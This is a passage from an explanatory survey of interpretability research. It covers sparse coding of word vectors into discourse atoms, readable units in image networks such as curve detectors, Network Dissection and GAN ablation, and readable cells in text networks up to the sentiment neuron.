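Evidence from real words also suggests that the logarithm preserves rare meanings only to a limited extent. *Probing for Semantic Classes* (Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues, 2019) used manual annotations in Wikipedia to label words with the classes of thing they can refer to, then tested whether classifiers could detect those classes from the embeddings. Single vectors generally represented frequent meanings well and rare ones poorly. A classifier could also predict accurately, from the vector alone, whether a word had one meaning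 or several.

### Splitting a vector into atoms

Even if the vector for "tie" is a sum, we can't tell from the sum alone which vectors were added. For example, (5, 3) is (5, 0) + (0, 3), but it is also (4, 1) + (1, 2), and infinitely many other pairs would work. Arora and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by looking for one set of directions, which they call atoms, that the whole vocabulary could share, with only a few needed for each word.

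This is sparse coding, a technique already common in neuroscience and image processing. For word vectors v_w, it looks for atoms A_j and coefficients α_wj that make the total squared error

Σ_w ‖v_w − Σ_j α_wj·A_j‖²

as small as possible, with at most k nonzero coefficients for each word. Neither the atoms nor the coefficients are known in advance. The algorithm, k-SVD, starts with randomly chosen word vectors as its atoms. It finds the best few atoms for each word, adjusts the atoms to reduce the error, and repeats the two steps.

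Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to about 60,000 300-dimensional word vectors they had trained on Wikipedia. They got the best results with about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word. The limit of five makes the atoms informative, because any 300 independent directions could reproduce every vector exactly if each word could use all of them.

In two dimensions, for example, let the atoms be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. If each word can use only one atom, only the second description is allowed. The first two atoms are enough to reach every point in the plane, but the third is useful if many word vectors lie along it.

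The random-walk model suggests that atoms should match meanings. In this model, a topic vector makes words with similar vectors more likely to appear. Each meaning of "tie" should belong to a different topic, or "discourse", hence "discourse atoms". The results fit these expectations fairly well. The coefficients were almost always positive, although the method allowed negative ones, and a word's five atoms usually pointed in quite different directions.

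The algorithm's result could depend on its random start, so the researchers ran it five times. About two thirds of the atoms in one run had a near-duplicate in the others, so most of them reflect something stable in the vectors. Merging the runs gave 2,376 atoms. Some had no useful meaning, such as those that grouped the usernames of Wikipedia editors or the surnames of people called Albert. The researchers removed these, along with atoms used to represent very many words, which left 2,095.

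### The atoms for "tie"

An atom has no label, so the researchers interpreted each one by the words nearest to it. For "tie", the five atoms were:

| Nearest words | Likely subject |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat, skirt, sleeved, pants | clothing |
| season, teams, winning, league, finished, championship | sports leagues |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser, clinching, scoreless, replay | individual matches |
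| wires, cables, wiring, electrical, wire, cable | wiring |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo, contralto, baritone, coloratura | opera singing |

The garment sense of "tie" has its own atom. The sporting sense has two, although a dictionary would probably list them as one meaning. The verb has no clear atom, unless the wiring atom partly reflects things that people tie together. The opera atom looks like a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say the last atom or two are often wrong. "Bank" has one atom for finance and one for rivers, but its other three centre on words such as "believe", "masjid" and "occult".

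Atoms therefore correspond more closely to subjects of conversation than to dictionary meanings, which is sometimes an advantage. When Arora and colleagues used the atoms to pick example sentences for "ring", the first sentence was about commutative rings in algebra, a meaning missing from WordNet, the hand-built dictionary they used for comparison.

### A line-up of meanings

Arora and colleagues tested the method with a task like a police line-up. They took 200 ambiguous words with 704 meanings in total and had students describe each meaning with eight related words. For the tool or weapon meaning of "axe", these included "handle", "harvest" and "battle". The test presents an ambiguous word with 20 such descriptions, some of its own meanings and the rest taken at random from other words. The task is to pick out the descriptions that belong to the word.

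Ten graduate students took the same test, each with 20 of the words. In the results below, precision is the share of chosen meanings that were correct, and recall is the share of correct meanings that were chosen.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers of English | 85% | 79% |
| Non-native speakers | 74% | 54% |
| Algorithm choosing two meanings | 76% | 50% |
| Algorithm choosing four meanings | 63% | 70% |

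Choosing at random would give a precision of about 18%, so the vectors clearly contain information about several meanings. The comparison with people is rougher because each group had only five students, and precision among the non-native speakers ranged from 51% to 94%.

The result also doesn't show how much the atoms contribute. The algorithm compares each description both with an atom and with the ambiguous word's own vector, which requires no sparse coding. A description of neckties would score well simply because its words are close to "tie". This resembles the nearest-neighbour shortcut that Linzen found in analogy tests. The algorithm also uses atoms from inflected forms, so for "tie" it can draw on the vectors for "ties" and "tied".

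The method also works with other embeddings. With three answers per word, GloVe vectors did almost as well, while precision was about two percentage points lower and recall about five points lower with word2vec's CBOW vectors.

### Making each dimension readable

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) used sparsity to produce vectors whose individual coordinates people could interpret. Their method, non-negative sparse embedding, factorises a PMI table into vectors with mostly zero entries and no negative ones. Because the entries can't be negative, they can only add properties to a word, not cancel them, which tends to make the coordinates easier to name. However, when Arora and colleagues ran their own method on these vectors, precision and recall in the line-up test both fell by 23 percentage points.

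Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, started from finished embeddings instead. They rewrote 300-dimensional GloVe and skip-gram vectors as vectors of 3,000 numbers, more than 90% of them zero. For a word vector x, a matrix D whose columns are the atoms, and a list of coefficients a, they minimised

‖x − D·a‖² + λ·(|a1| + |a2| + …)

plus a small term that keeps the atoms from growing too long. The second part penalises every nonzero coefficient in proportion to its size, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. A larger λ gives more zeros, but there is no fixed limit per word. The GloVe version was 91% zeros, which still leaves about 270 nonzero numbers per word, against at most five for Arora and colleagues. The new vectors are sparse relative to their length, but a typical word's description is hardly shorter than the original 300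 numbers.

Faruqui and colleagues used a word-intrusion test to find out whether the new coordinates were easier to interpret. A judge sees five words in random order. Four are the highest-scoring words on one coordinate. The fifth, the intruder, scores in the bottom half on that coordinate but in the top 10% on another. In the set "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". If the coordinate represents something recognisable, the intruder should be easy to spot.

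Three judges each saw 100 sets from the original vectors and 100 from the sparse ones, drawn from four embeddings. They found the intruder 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The top words for one coordinate of an original embedding were "'ll, could, faced, lacking, seriously, scored", while those for one coordinate of its sparse version were "fracture, breathing, wound, tissue, relief".

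Judges scored 57% even on the arbitrary axes of an ordinary embedding, so they could often see what the top words had in common. A coherent list of top words is therefore weak evidence that a direction is special unless there is a comparison like this one. The test also used only the 25 coordinates of each embedding with the most variance, and it provides no evidence about the words in the middle of a coordinate's range.

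### From fixed vectors to changing ones

A transformer doesn't have to keep all the meanings of a word in one vector, because its layers can revise the vector using the surrounding text. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) used sparse coding to observe this in BERT, a language model from 2018. They studied a version with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. They first tried to interpret individual coordinates and found them meaningless. They then learned a single set of non-negative atoms, which they call transformer factors, for the vectors from all layers, so that they could follow the same factor from layer to layer.

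One factor responded to the word "left". At the input, its strongest activations included "left" in every sense, as in "left hand" and "he left his family". By the second layer most of them were for the verb meaning to depart, and by the fourth all of them were. To test more than the strongest examples, Yun and colleagues took sentences containing "left" from a collection with hand-labelled parts of speech and trained a simple classifier to decide from this one activation whether "left" was a verb. The classifier scored 96.5% on a measure that combines precision and recall, slightly above the 96.3% scored by a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. The comparison is uneven, because a general tagger has to label every word, while this classifier only had to find a threshold for one.

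Other factors responded to patterns in whole phrases, and one of these responded to a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets. None of its 200 strongest activations fitted that pattern at the fourth or sixth layer, but 64.5% did at the eighth and 95.5% at the tenth.

Yun and colleagues interpreted another factor as a detector of consecutive adjectives and tested it by editing a sentence from a music review. The original, which described an album as full of "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun" songs, gave an activation of 9.5. Replacing the adjectives with other favourable ones gave 9.2, unfavourable ones gave 8.2, and neutral ones, such as "smooth" and "electronic", gave 6.2. An unrelated sentence with a quotation mark gave zero. The researchers took this as confirmation, but cutting the first three adjectives so that only "thrilling" remained before "and sometimes downright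 silly" gave 7.8, which is higher than the 6.2 for the longer list of neutral adjectives. The factor may therefore respond to expressions of opinion as much as to a run of adjectives, in which case the label is slightly wrong even if it fits all the strongest examples.

### Does the model use the atoms?

Arora and colleagues wrote that a word's meanings lie in "linear superposition", by which they meant only a weighted sum. It is a stronger claim to say that superposition is a property of the network itself. Finding 2,000 useful atoms in 300 dimensions suggests this might be true, because at most 300 directions can be perpendicular to one another. But the analyst chooses the number of atoms. Faruqui and colleagues chose 3,000, also in 300 dimensions, because that worked best on language tasks. Arora and colleagues also applied sparse coding to the atoms themselves, using 200 broader ones,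 and found that the atom for biochemistry was roughly the sum of those for biology and chemistry. If atoms can be broken down further, it isn't clear which level, if any, the model works at.

For word2vec, the distinction barely makes sense. The model uses the vector of "tie" only to take its dot product with the vectors of possible neighbours, such as "equaliser". Splitting "tie" into atoms splits the dot product into a term for each atom plus a remainder. Any other way of splitting the vector gives the same total, so the model's calculation gives no reason to prefer one set of atoms over another. Removing the atom for matches would lower the score of "equaliser", but so would removing any other component that has a positive dot product with the vector of "equaliser".

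A transformer is different because its later layers apply nonlinear functions to the vectors they receive. Those layers could respond strongly to one direction and ignore another, so removing a factor and seeing what the model then gets wrong would test whether the model relies on it. Yun and colleagues changed the text that BERT read but did not edit its activations directly, so we can learn from their results when a factor is active, but not whether BERT relies on it. Researchers have since run such tests with sparse autoencoders, small networks that perform sparse coding on activations.

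## Do units in image networks detect things people can name?

The axes of a word embedding are arbitrary, but an image network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which is a reason to examine its units one at a time. Most image networks of the 2010s were convolutional. A convolutional unit applies the same small template of weights at every position in an image, producing a grid of activations that shows where the template fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" more broadly, for anything, including a direction, that turns the input into a single number, but the early claims were about single neurons and convolutional units.

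### A face neuron without labels

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, tested whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabeled images. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines for three days. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input from an internal code. Training also penalized the use of many groups of units for each image.

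They then tested every neuron on 37,000 images, 13,026 of faces and the rest of other objects. For each neuron, they tried 20 activation thresholds and kept the one that best separated faces from everything else.

| Method | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Always answering "not a face" | 64.8% |
| Best neuron before training | 67.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% |
| Best neuron after training without face images | 72.5% |
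| Best of 100,000 image patches used as templates | 74.0% |
| Best neuron after normal training | 81.7% |

The researchers chose the best neuron using the same images they used to measure its accuracy, which inflates the result. The inflation is probably small, because the best neuron in the untrained network was chosen the same way and barely beat always giving the same answer. In the most informative control, the researchers used face-detection software to remove images with faces from the training set, and accuracy dropped to 72.5%. This suggests that the neuron had learned from faces and not just from round shapes in general.

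The same network had one neuron that detected cat faces with about 75% accuracy and another that detected human bodies with about 77%. The best templates reached about 68% on each. The cat neuron is clearly sensitive to cats, but it misclassifies about a quarter of the images, so it is a poor detector.

Le and colleagues also searched numerically for the image that would activate the face neuron most, and the result looked like a face. This technique, now called feature visualisation, changes the pixels of an image in small steps, much as training changes weights, to raise the activation of a chosen unit.

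### Objects in a scene classifier

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network trained on 2.4 million photographs to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The training labels identified the scene but not the objects in it.

To find out which parts of a photograph mattered, the researchers removed one segment at a time until the network got the scene wrong. At each step, they removed the segment whose loss least reduced the score for the correct scene. For bedrooms, the last version the network still recognised included the bed in 87% of cases and the wall in only 28%. For art galleries, it included paintings in 81% of cases.

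They then showed crowd workers the 60 images that activated each unit most, cropped to the active region. The workers named a common theme, marked the images that didn't fit it, and said whether the theme was a colour, a texture, an object or something else. In each layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images.

In the last convolutional stage, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each lamp unit preferring a particular type of lamp. A network with the same design but trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled object images that includes many animals, had 15 units that detected dogs.

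The task a network is trained on seems to determine which objects its units detect. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with the number of scene types for which that object was the most informative clue (0.84) than with how often the object appeared in scenes (0.54).

The workers saw only each unit's strongest responses, so these labels have the same weakness as the lists of top words that Faruqui and colleagues showed their judges.

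### Scoring the overlap

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the workers' judgement with a measurement over a whole dataset. They combined several image collections into one with 1,197 labelled concepts, from colours to scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark the pixels where the concept appears.

For each unit k, the method sets a threshold that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image x and marks the region M_k(x) where the activation is above the threshold. If L_c(x) is the region labelled with concept c, the score is

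IoU(k,c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where the sums run over images. IoU stands for intersection over union. The numerator counts the pixels in both regions and the denominator counts those in at least one, so a perfect match scores 1. The unit gets the label of its best-matching concept, and counts as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

That threshold is low. Suppose a dataset has a million pixels, a unit is active on 5,000 of them, and cars cover 10,000. If the two regions share 600 pixels, their union has 14,400 and the score is 0.042, so the unit passes as a car detector. Yet 88% of its active region lies outside cars, and it misses 94% of the car pixels. By chance the regions would share about 50 pixels and score 0.003, so the association is real, but a unit can pass the test without being a reliable car detector.

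The score can also understate how selective a unit is. If sky covers 100,000 of the million pixels, a unit that is active only on sky can't score more than 5,000/100,000 = 0.05.

MIT CSAIL, the researchers' laboratory, has posted results online for the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. Late in training, 99 of the layer's 256 units (39%) passed, and they covered 61 concepts. An early snapshot already had 88 passing units, but they covered only 29 concepts, and ten of those units detected grass. The variety of detectors roughly doubled during training, while their number changed little. Unit 2, for example, detected grass in the early snapshot and trees in the later one.

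People could interpret more units than the threshold suggests. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared human descriptions with the automatic labels for units in all five convolutional layers of a similar scene classifier. Raters saw the image patches that activated a unit most and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. The last two columns cover only the units that people could interpret.

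| Layer | Units people could interpret | Of these, colours or textures | Of these, objects | Approval of human labels | Approval of automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 98 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 108 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 91 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 35 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

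Units shift from detecting colours and textures to detecting objects in the later layers, as one would expect if each layer builds on the one before. The automatic labels are poor in the first layer, partly because the dataset has few words for simple patterns. Every label has to come from the dataset's list, so a unit that people described as "horizontal lines" was labelled "crosswalk".

The training task also matters. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour. Networks trained without human labels generally had many texture detectors and few object detectors. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors but raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5%. A network can therefore perform well without readable units. Randomly rotating the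 layer's axes need not affect performance either, but it removed 80% of the distinct concepts the units had matched.

### Is a unit that responds to aeroplanes an aeroplane detector?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) objected to the word "detector". They examined units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors. As classifiers, these units missed many examples of the object and responded to many images without it.

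Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) seem at first to contradict this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They studied a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, including airfields and runways, but with no label for aeroplanes. Unit 150 still matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 0.09. They then used the unit's highest activation in each image to identify aeroplanes in ImageNet, whose pictures the network had never seen, and got a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on images with and without the object) of 85.6%.

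The two findings are compatible because only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes. Suppose the unit is right 85.6% of the time, both on images with aeroplanes and on images without them. Given one image from each class, it would activate on an average of about 1.7 of the two aeroplane images and about 144 of the other 998. Its activation is good evidence about aeroplanes, but most of the images that activate it would not contain one. A later layer can still make good use of such a unit by combining it with others.

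### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, spent months studying ten neurons rather than surveying whole layers. The neurons are in layer 3b of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which was trained to classify the objects in ImageNet. Curves are a good test case because they are easy to draw and the layer is close enough to the input to trace the calculation back to the pixels. Much of the work concerned one neuron, 3b:379.

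Feature visualisation always produced a curve for these neurons, even when the researchers also optimised the images to differ from one another. If a neuron had responded equally strongly to curves and, say, fur, some of the images should have shown fur.

The images that activate a neuron most strongly don't show how it usually behaves. 3b:379 is active in about 11% of cases, so Cammarata also sampled ordinary photographs from across its whole range of activation. He sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves close to the preferred orientation, imperfect curves, curves turned more than 45 degrees away, and images without a curve. Curves close to the preferred orientation produced the strongest activations, and imperfect curves produced weaker ones. Curves turned more than 45 degrees away produced the most negative values, which ReLU set to zero.

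Most images that activate the neuron, however, do so only weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of them. When the researchers weighted images by how strongly they activated the neuron, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its total output. They attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and noise, and they showed that faint curves had contributed to the activation in many of the doubtful images. This is plausible, but 45% is a large share to explain this way, and the explanation depends on interpreting pictures made from the neuron's own inputs.

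Another worry was that the neuron might have been a clock detector, because many of the images that activated it most strongly were of clocks. Before ReLU, each activation in the previous layer adds exactly its value times its weight to the neuron's value. Pictures made from these contributions showed the curved edges in the images.

The ten neurons also form a family, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. When the researchers rotated an image, each neuron's response rose and fell in a bell-shaped curve, and as one neuron became inactive, another became active. These tuning curves, a standard tool in neuroscience, left two large gaps in the range of orientations, which neurons that respond to two orientations partly fill.

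The researchers used drawings so that they could fully control the stimulus. Simple drawn curves raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and colour hardly mattered. Angles caused weaker responses, which grew as the corner became rounder, so the neurons respond to curvature and not only to lines at certain orientations. But some tiny changes to a drawing shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so the neurons are less stable than one would expect of a "curve detector".

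All these experiments compare inputs with outputs. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) instead used the network's weights to work out how it detects curves, then built an artificial network that uses the same method. The curve detectors in layer 3b build on simpler ones in the previous layer, which also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. Rebuilding the method is the most demanding of the tests, because someone who had misread the weights would be unlikely to produce a working curve detector.

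The case for curve detectors is strong because the methods have different weaknesses. Coincidences such as the clocks could make results from photographs misleading, but the drawings contain no clocks. The photographs, in turn, show whether the results hold on the network's normal kind of input, which the drawings don't resemble. However, the evidence covers ten neurons chosen because they looked interpretable, and the researchers say plainly that not every neuron is meaningful.

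Neurons also become harder to label deeper in the network. Neuron 4a:406, in the next layer, looked like a detector of upward curves, but it also had puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found curve features that the study of single neurons had missed.

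### A neuron for Spider-Man

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. They reported neurons that respond to a subject however it is presented, unlike the curve detectors, which respond to a shape.

A 2005 study of neurons in the human brain inspired this work. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes one neuron that fired for photographs of the actor Halle Berry, even in costume as Catwoman, and for drawings of her and for her written name, but not for other famous actors. In CLIP, neuron 244 of the penultimate layer responds to photographs of Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of him, and to images of the written word "spider". A neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people, by contrast, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them.

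Such responses make sense given CLIP's training, because captions use the same name for a photograph and a drawing, and reading the text in an image often helps match it with its caption. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP does better than earlier systems on sketches, cartoons and statues, and these responses may help explain why.

But neuron 244 also responds to real spiders and spider-themed icons, so it isn't quite a counterpart of the Halle Berry neuron. It covers a cluster of related things rather than one character. Goh and colleagues also found no neuron specific to Jennifer Aniston, but they did find one for the television series "Friends" that responds to her. The discourse atoms of word vectors were similarly broad. Whether to call the Spider-Man neuron one feature or two depends on how finely we divide topics.

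### Arithmetic on faces

Image generators work in the opposite direction, from numbers to pictures. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator turns a random vector into an image, while a second network tries to distinguish the generator's images from real photographs. Each network improves by competing with the other.

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried the king and queen calculation on the input vectors of an image generator called DCGAN. They took vectors that produced images of men with glasses, subtracted vectors for men without glasses, and added vectors for women without glasses. The generator produced an image of a woman with glasses from the result.

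*Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) notes that this worked poorly with one vector for each group but well with the average of three. As with word offsets, averaging partly cancels the details specific to each example, such as a face's pose and hair. If these details are independent from one face to the next, averaging three vectors reduces them by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

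The image result is more convincing than the word result in one respect. A generator produces an image for any vector, so the right answer can't come from a rule that excludes the question words. But the researchers judged only a few sets of pictures by eye, while the word result rests on thousands of scored questions.

### Switching units off

The arithmetic changes a generator's whole input. Researchers can find out what single units do by setting their activations to zero, which is called ablation, and seeing what changes.

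Bau and colleagues first measured how well their scene classifier could tell ski resorts from other scenes. Its balanced accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Switching off the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer reduced this to 64.0%. Those four units had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, although accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene hardly changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept only those 20 and switched off the other 492, the network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy but recognised little else.

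The pattern held across all the scenes. On average, removing a scene's top 20 units reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the network relies on a few units to recognize each scene. It is weaker evidence for the units' labels, because the researchers chose the units by how much removing them hurt accuracy, not by which concepts they matched. The labels do fit for ski resorts, and units important to many scenes tended to match concepts more closely than units important to one or none.

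They also altered a photograph of a ski resort, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while the units for beds, heads and sofas became more active in parts of the image that contained none of these things. Given the units' labels, these are the changes one would expect when the network mistakes a ski resort for a bedroom.

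In image generators, it is easier to test a unit's label by switching the unit off, because the image shows whether the object disappears. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) identified groups of units related to objects in generated scenes. For the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues used a generator trained on photographs of churches and ranked the units in one layer by how well they matched trees in its output. Switching off the top 20 units reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% over 10,000 images. Other objects stayed the same, and the generator filled the gaps with the walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

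However, almost half of the tree area remained, so other units must also contribute to trees. In a generator trained on kitchens, a unit associated with windows predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window, but the generator often produced windows without activating that unit. A concept can therefore be spread over many units even when the units are labeled correctly.

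The researchers also switched units on, forcing 20 door units to a high activation at chosen places in a scene. A door usually appeared if the place was on a building, most easily where there was already a window, and its size and style suited its surroundings. The same activations almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree. A unit's effect therefore depends on the activity of other units, and "door" describes what these units usually contribute.

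### Can people predict a unit from its pictures?

Many of these labels depend on someone looking at images that strongly activate a unit. Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested how well such images help people predict a unit's response. Participants saw images that activated a unit of InceptionV1 strongly or weakly, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more. Synthetic images from feature visualisation helped them do better than chance, but ordinary photographs that activated the unit strongly helped more. Feature visualisation may still be useful for ruling out coincidences such as the clocks.

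Feature visualisation can also be misleading about what a unit detects. Suppose a unit's activation reaches 10 for photographs of dogs but 50 for a strange pattern that never occurs in photographs. A search for the strongest activation will produce the pattern, although the unit detects dogs in practice. Geirhos and colleagues (2023) modified networks so that their feature visualisations showed images the researchers had chosen, while the networks processed ordinary photographs as before. They also found that unmodified networks process feature visualisations quite differently from photographs. The case for curve detectors still holds up fairly well, because the evidence from photographs, drawings and weights doesn't depend on these synthetic images.

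Units have not become easier to read as image networks have improved. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) gave people a similar prediction task for networks of different sizes, designs and training sets. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units more readable, and none of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel published an automated version of the test and used it to compare hundreds of image networks. Those that classified images more accurately tended to have less readable units. The curve detectors, the best-documented readable neurons, come from GoogLeNet, which is comparatively easy to read.

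## Do units in text networks carry readable meanings?

The earliest clear example of readable units is much older than the image networks. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a small network on facts about two families, one English and one Italian. The facts were not given as sentences. Each family had twelve members in three generations, and the two family trees had the same shape, so everyone had a counterpart in the other family. For example, the English married couple Christopher and Penelope corresponded to Roberto and Maria in the Italian family.

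### Two matching families

Each fact consists of a person, a relationship and a second person, as in "Christopher, wife, Penelope". The two trees contain 104 such facts, which use twelve relationships, from "father" to "niece". The network receives the first person and the relationship, and has to output the second person.

The input has one unit for each of the 24 people, and only one of these units is on at a time. The 24 input vectors are all perpendicular, so they don't encode that Christopher has more in common with Penelope than with the Italian child Sophia. The information about the person then has to pass through a layer of only six units. Another six units encode the relationship, and later layers combine the two and switch on the right outputs. Colin has two aunts, so for "Colin, aunt" two outputs should be on.

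Hinton trained the network for 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, then examined the weights into the six person units. Because only one input is on at a time, the 24 weights into a unit show how it responds to every possible person. A list of the words or images that activate a unit most strongly can mislead because it leaves out the other inputs, but these weights cover all of them.

Unit 1 mainly separated English people from Italian ones. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so each person had a vector very similar to that of their counterpart in the other family, and the network could apply what it learned about one family to the other. Unit 2 encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. None of these properties appeared in the inputs, but they help with the task. For instance,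 a wife belongs to the same generation as her husband, so knowing his generation rules out most of the candidates.

The network learned properties that were useful for its task, which aren't always the ones people would mention first. None of the six units representing the first person encoded that person's sex, because the relationship already determines the sex of the second person. An aunt, for example, is always a woman. One of the six relationship units predicted only the sex of the answer.

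Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights and tested it each time on the four remaining facts. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Eight answers are very few, but a method that relied on direct associations between people would have done badly, because the correct answer had never appeared in training with the first person in the fact.

Hinton also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that only useful weights stayed large. This amounts to penalising the sum of the squared weights. A single weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two weights of 0.5 add only 0.5 in total, so training sometimes produced two similar units at half strength where one would have been enough. A readable unit may therefore not be the only one that encodes its property, even in a tiny network.

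### Cells that track quotation marks

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, looked for readable units in networks trained on real text. The networks read *War and Peace* or the source code of Linux one character at a time and predicted the next character. Most of the analysis concerned the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose units, called cells, can hold a value for many steps. At each character, a cell's value changes according to

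new value = f × old value + i × g

where f and i lie between 0 and 1 and g lies between −1 and 1. The network computes all three afresh for every cell at every step. With f = 1 and i = 0, the cell keeps its value, which is what it would need to do to remember that a quotation is still open. With f = 1 and i × g = −0.02, it would count down steadily, from 1 to −0.4 over a line of 70 characters.

To find out what a cell did, the researchers coloured each character of a text according to the cell's value, from red for −1 to blue for +1, and looked for patterns. One cell's value started high on each line and fell until the line break. Other cells were active inside quotation marks, inside comments, or in the brackets after an "if" in code. Another cell's value rose with the code's indentation, which marks how deeply blocks are nested.

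The quotation cell is especially convincing because it stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters. During training, corrections could reach back only 100 characters, so the network never learned directly from longer dependencies. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first learn from short passages and then extend the pattern to long ones.

The networks' predictions also showed that they tracked structure over long distances. The researchers compared the LSTM with a statistical model that used only the previous 20 characters. When a closing brace in the Linux code came within 20 characters of its opening brace, the LSTM predicted it only slightly better than the other model. At greater distances its advantage was much larger, though it shrank beyond about 60 characters. So the network must have stored information about open braces. But the researchers didn't switch off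 any readable cells, so we don't know how much the predictions depended on them.

The paper shows selected examples and doesn't count the cells without a readable role. Karpathy roughly estimated at the time that 5% of cells had learned something readable, and that a large share did nothing he could interpret.

### One unit for the mood of a review

The cells in Karpathy's networks tracked punctuation and layout. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported a unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. Their network was a variant of the LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units. They trained it for a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion characters, with no task except to predict the next one. (Strictly, it predicted bytes, the small units of storage in which computers encode characters.)

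They then used the network to classify reviews as positive or negative. After the network had processed a whole review, the final values of its 4,096 units became the input to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The researchers trained this classifier on labelled reviews and penalised the absolute size of each weight, much as Faruqui and colleagues had penalised coefficients to make word vectors sparse. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, which led the researchers to one that seemed to account for most of its performance.

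This unit's final values on IMDB film reviews formed two clearly separate groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones. A single threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit contained almost all the information about sentiment the network had kept.

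The comparison doesn't show that the other units lack information about sentiment. Adding units that contain the same information as the sentiment neuron will barely improve the classifier. The penalty on weights can also hide such units. Suppose one unit is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and another is +0.5 and −0.5. To get a score of 1 for a positive review, the classifier can give the first unit a weight of 1 or the second a weight of 2. The first option has a smaller penalty, so the second unit gets a weight of zero even though it separates the reviews perfectly. Hinton's penalty on squared weights would use both units, with weights of 0.8 and 0.4. A classifier that selects few units is still useful for finding a good predictor.

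Radford and colleagues also tested whether the sentiment neuron affected the text the network generated. A network that predicts the next character can generate text by choosing a character, adding it to the text and predicting again. Holding the neuron at +1 throughout this process produced favourable reviews, such as one that began "Best hammock ever!", and holding it at −1 produced negative reviews about broken or badly fitting products.

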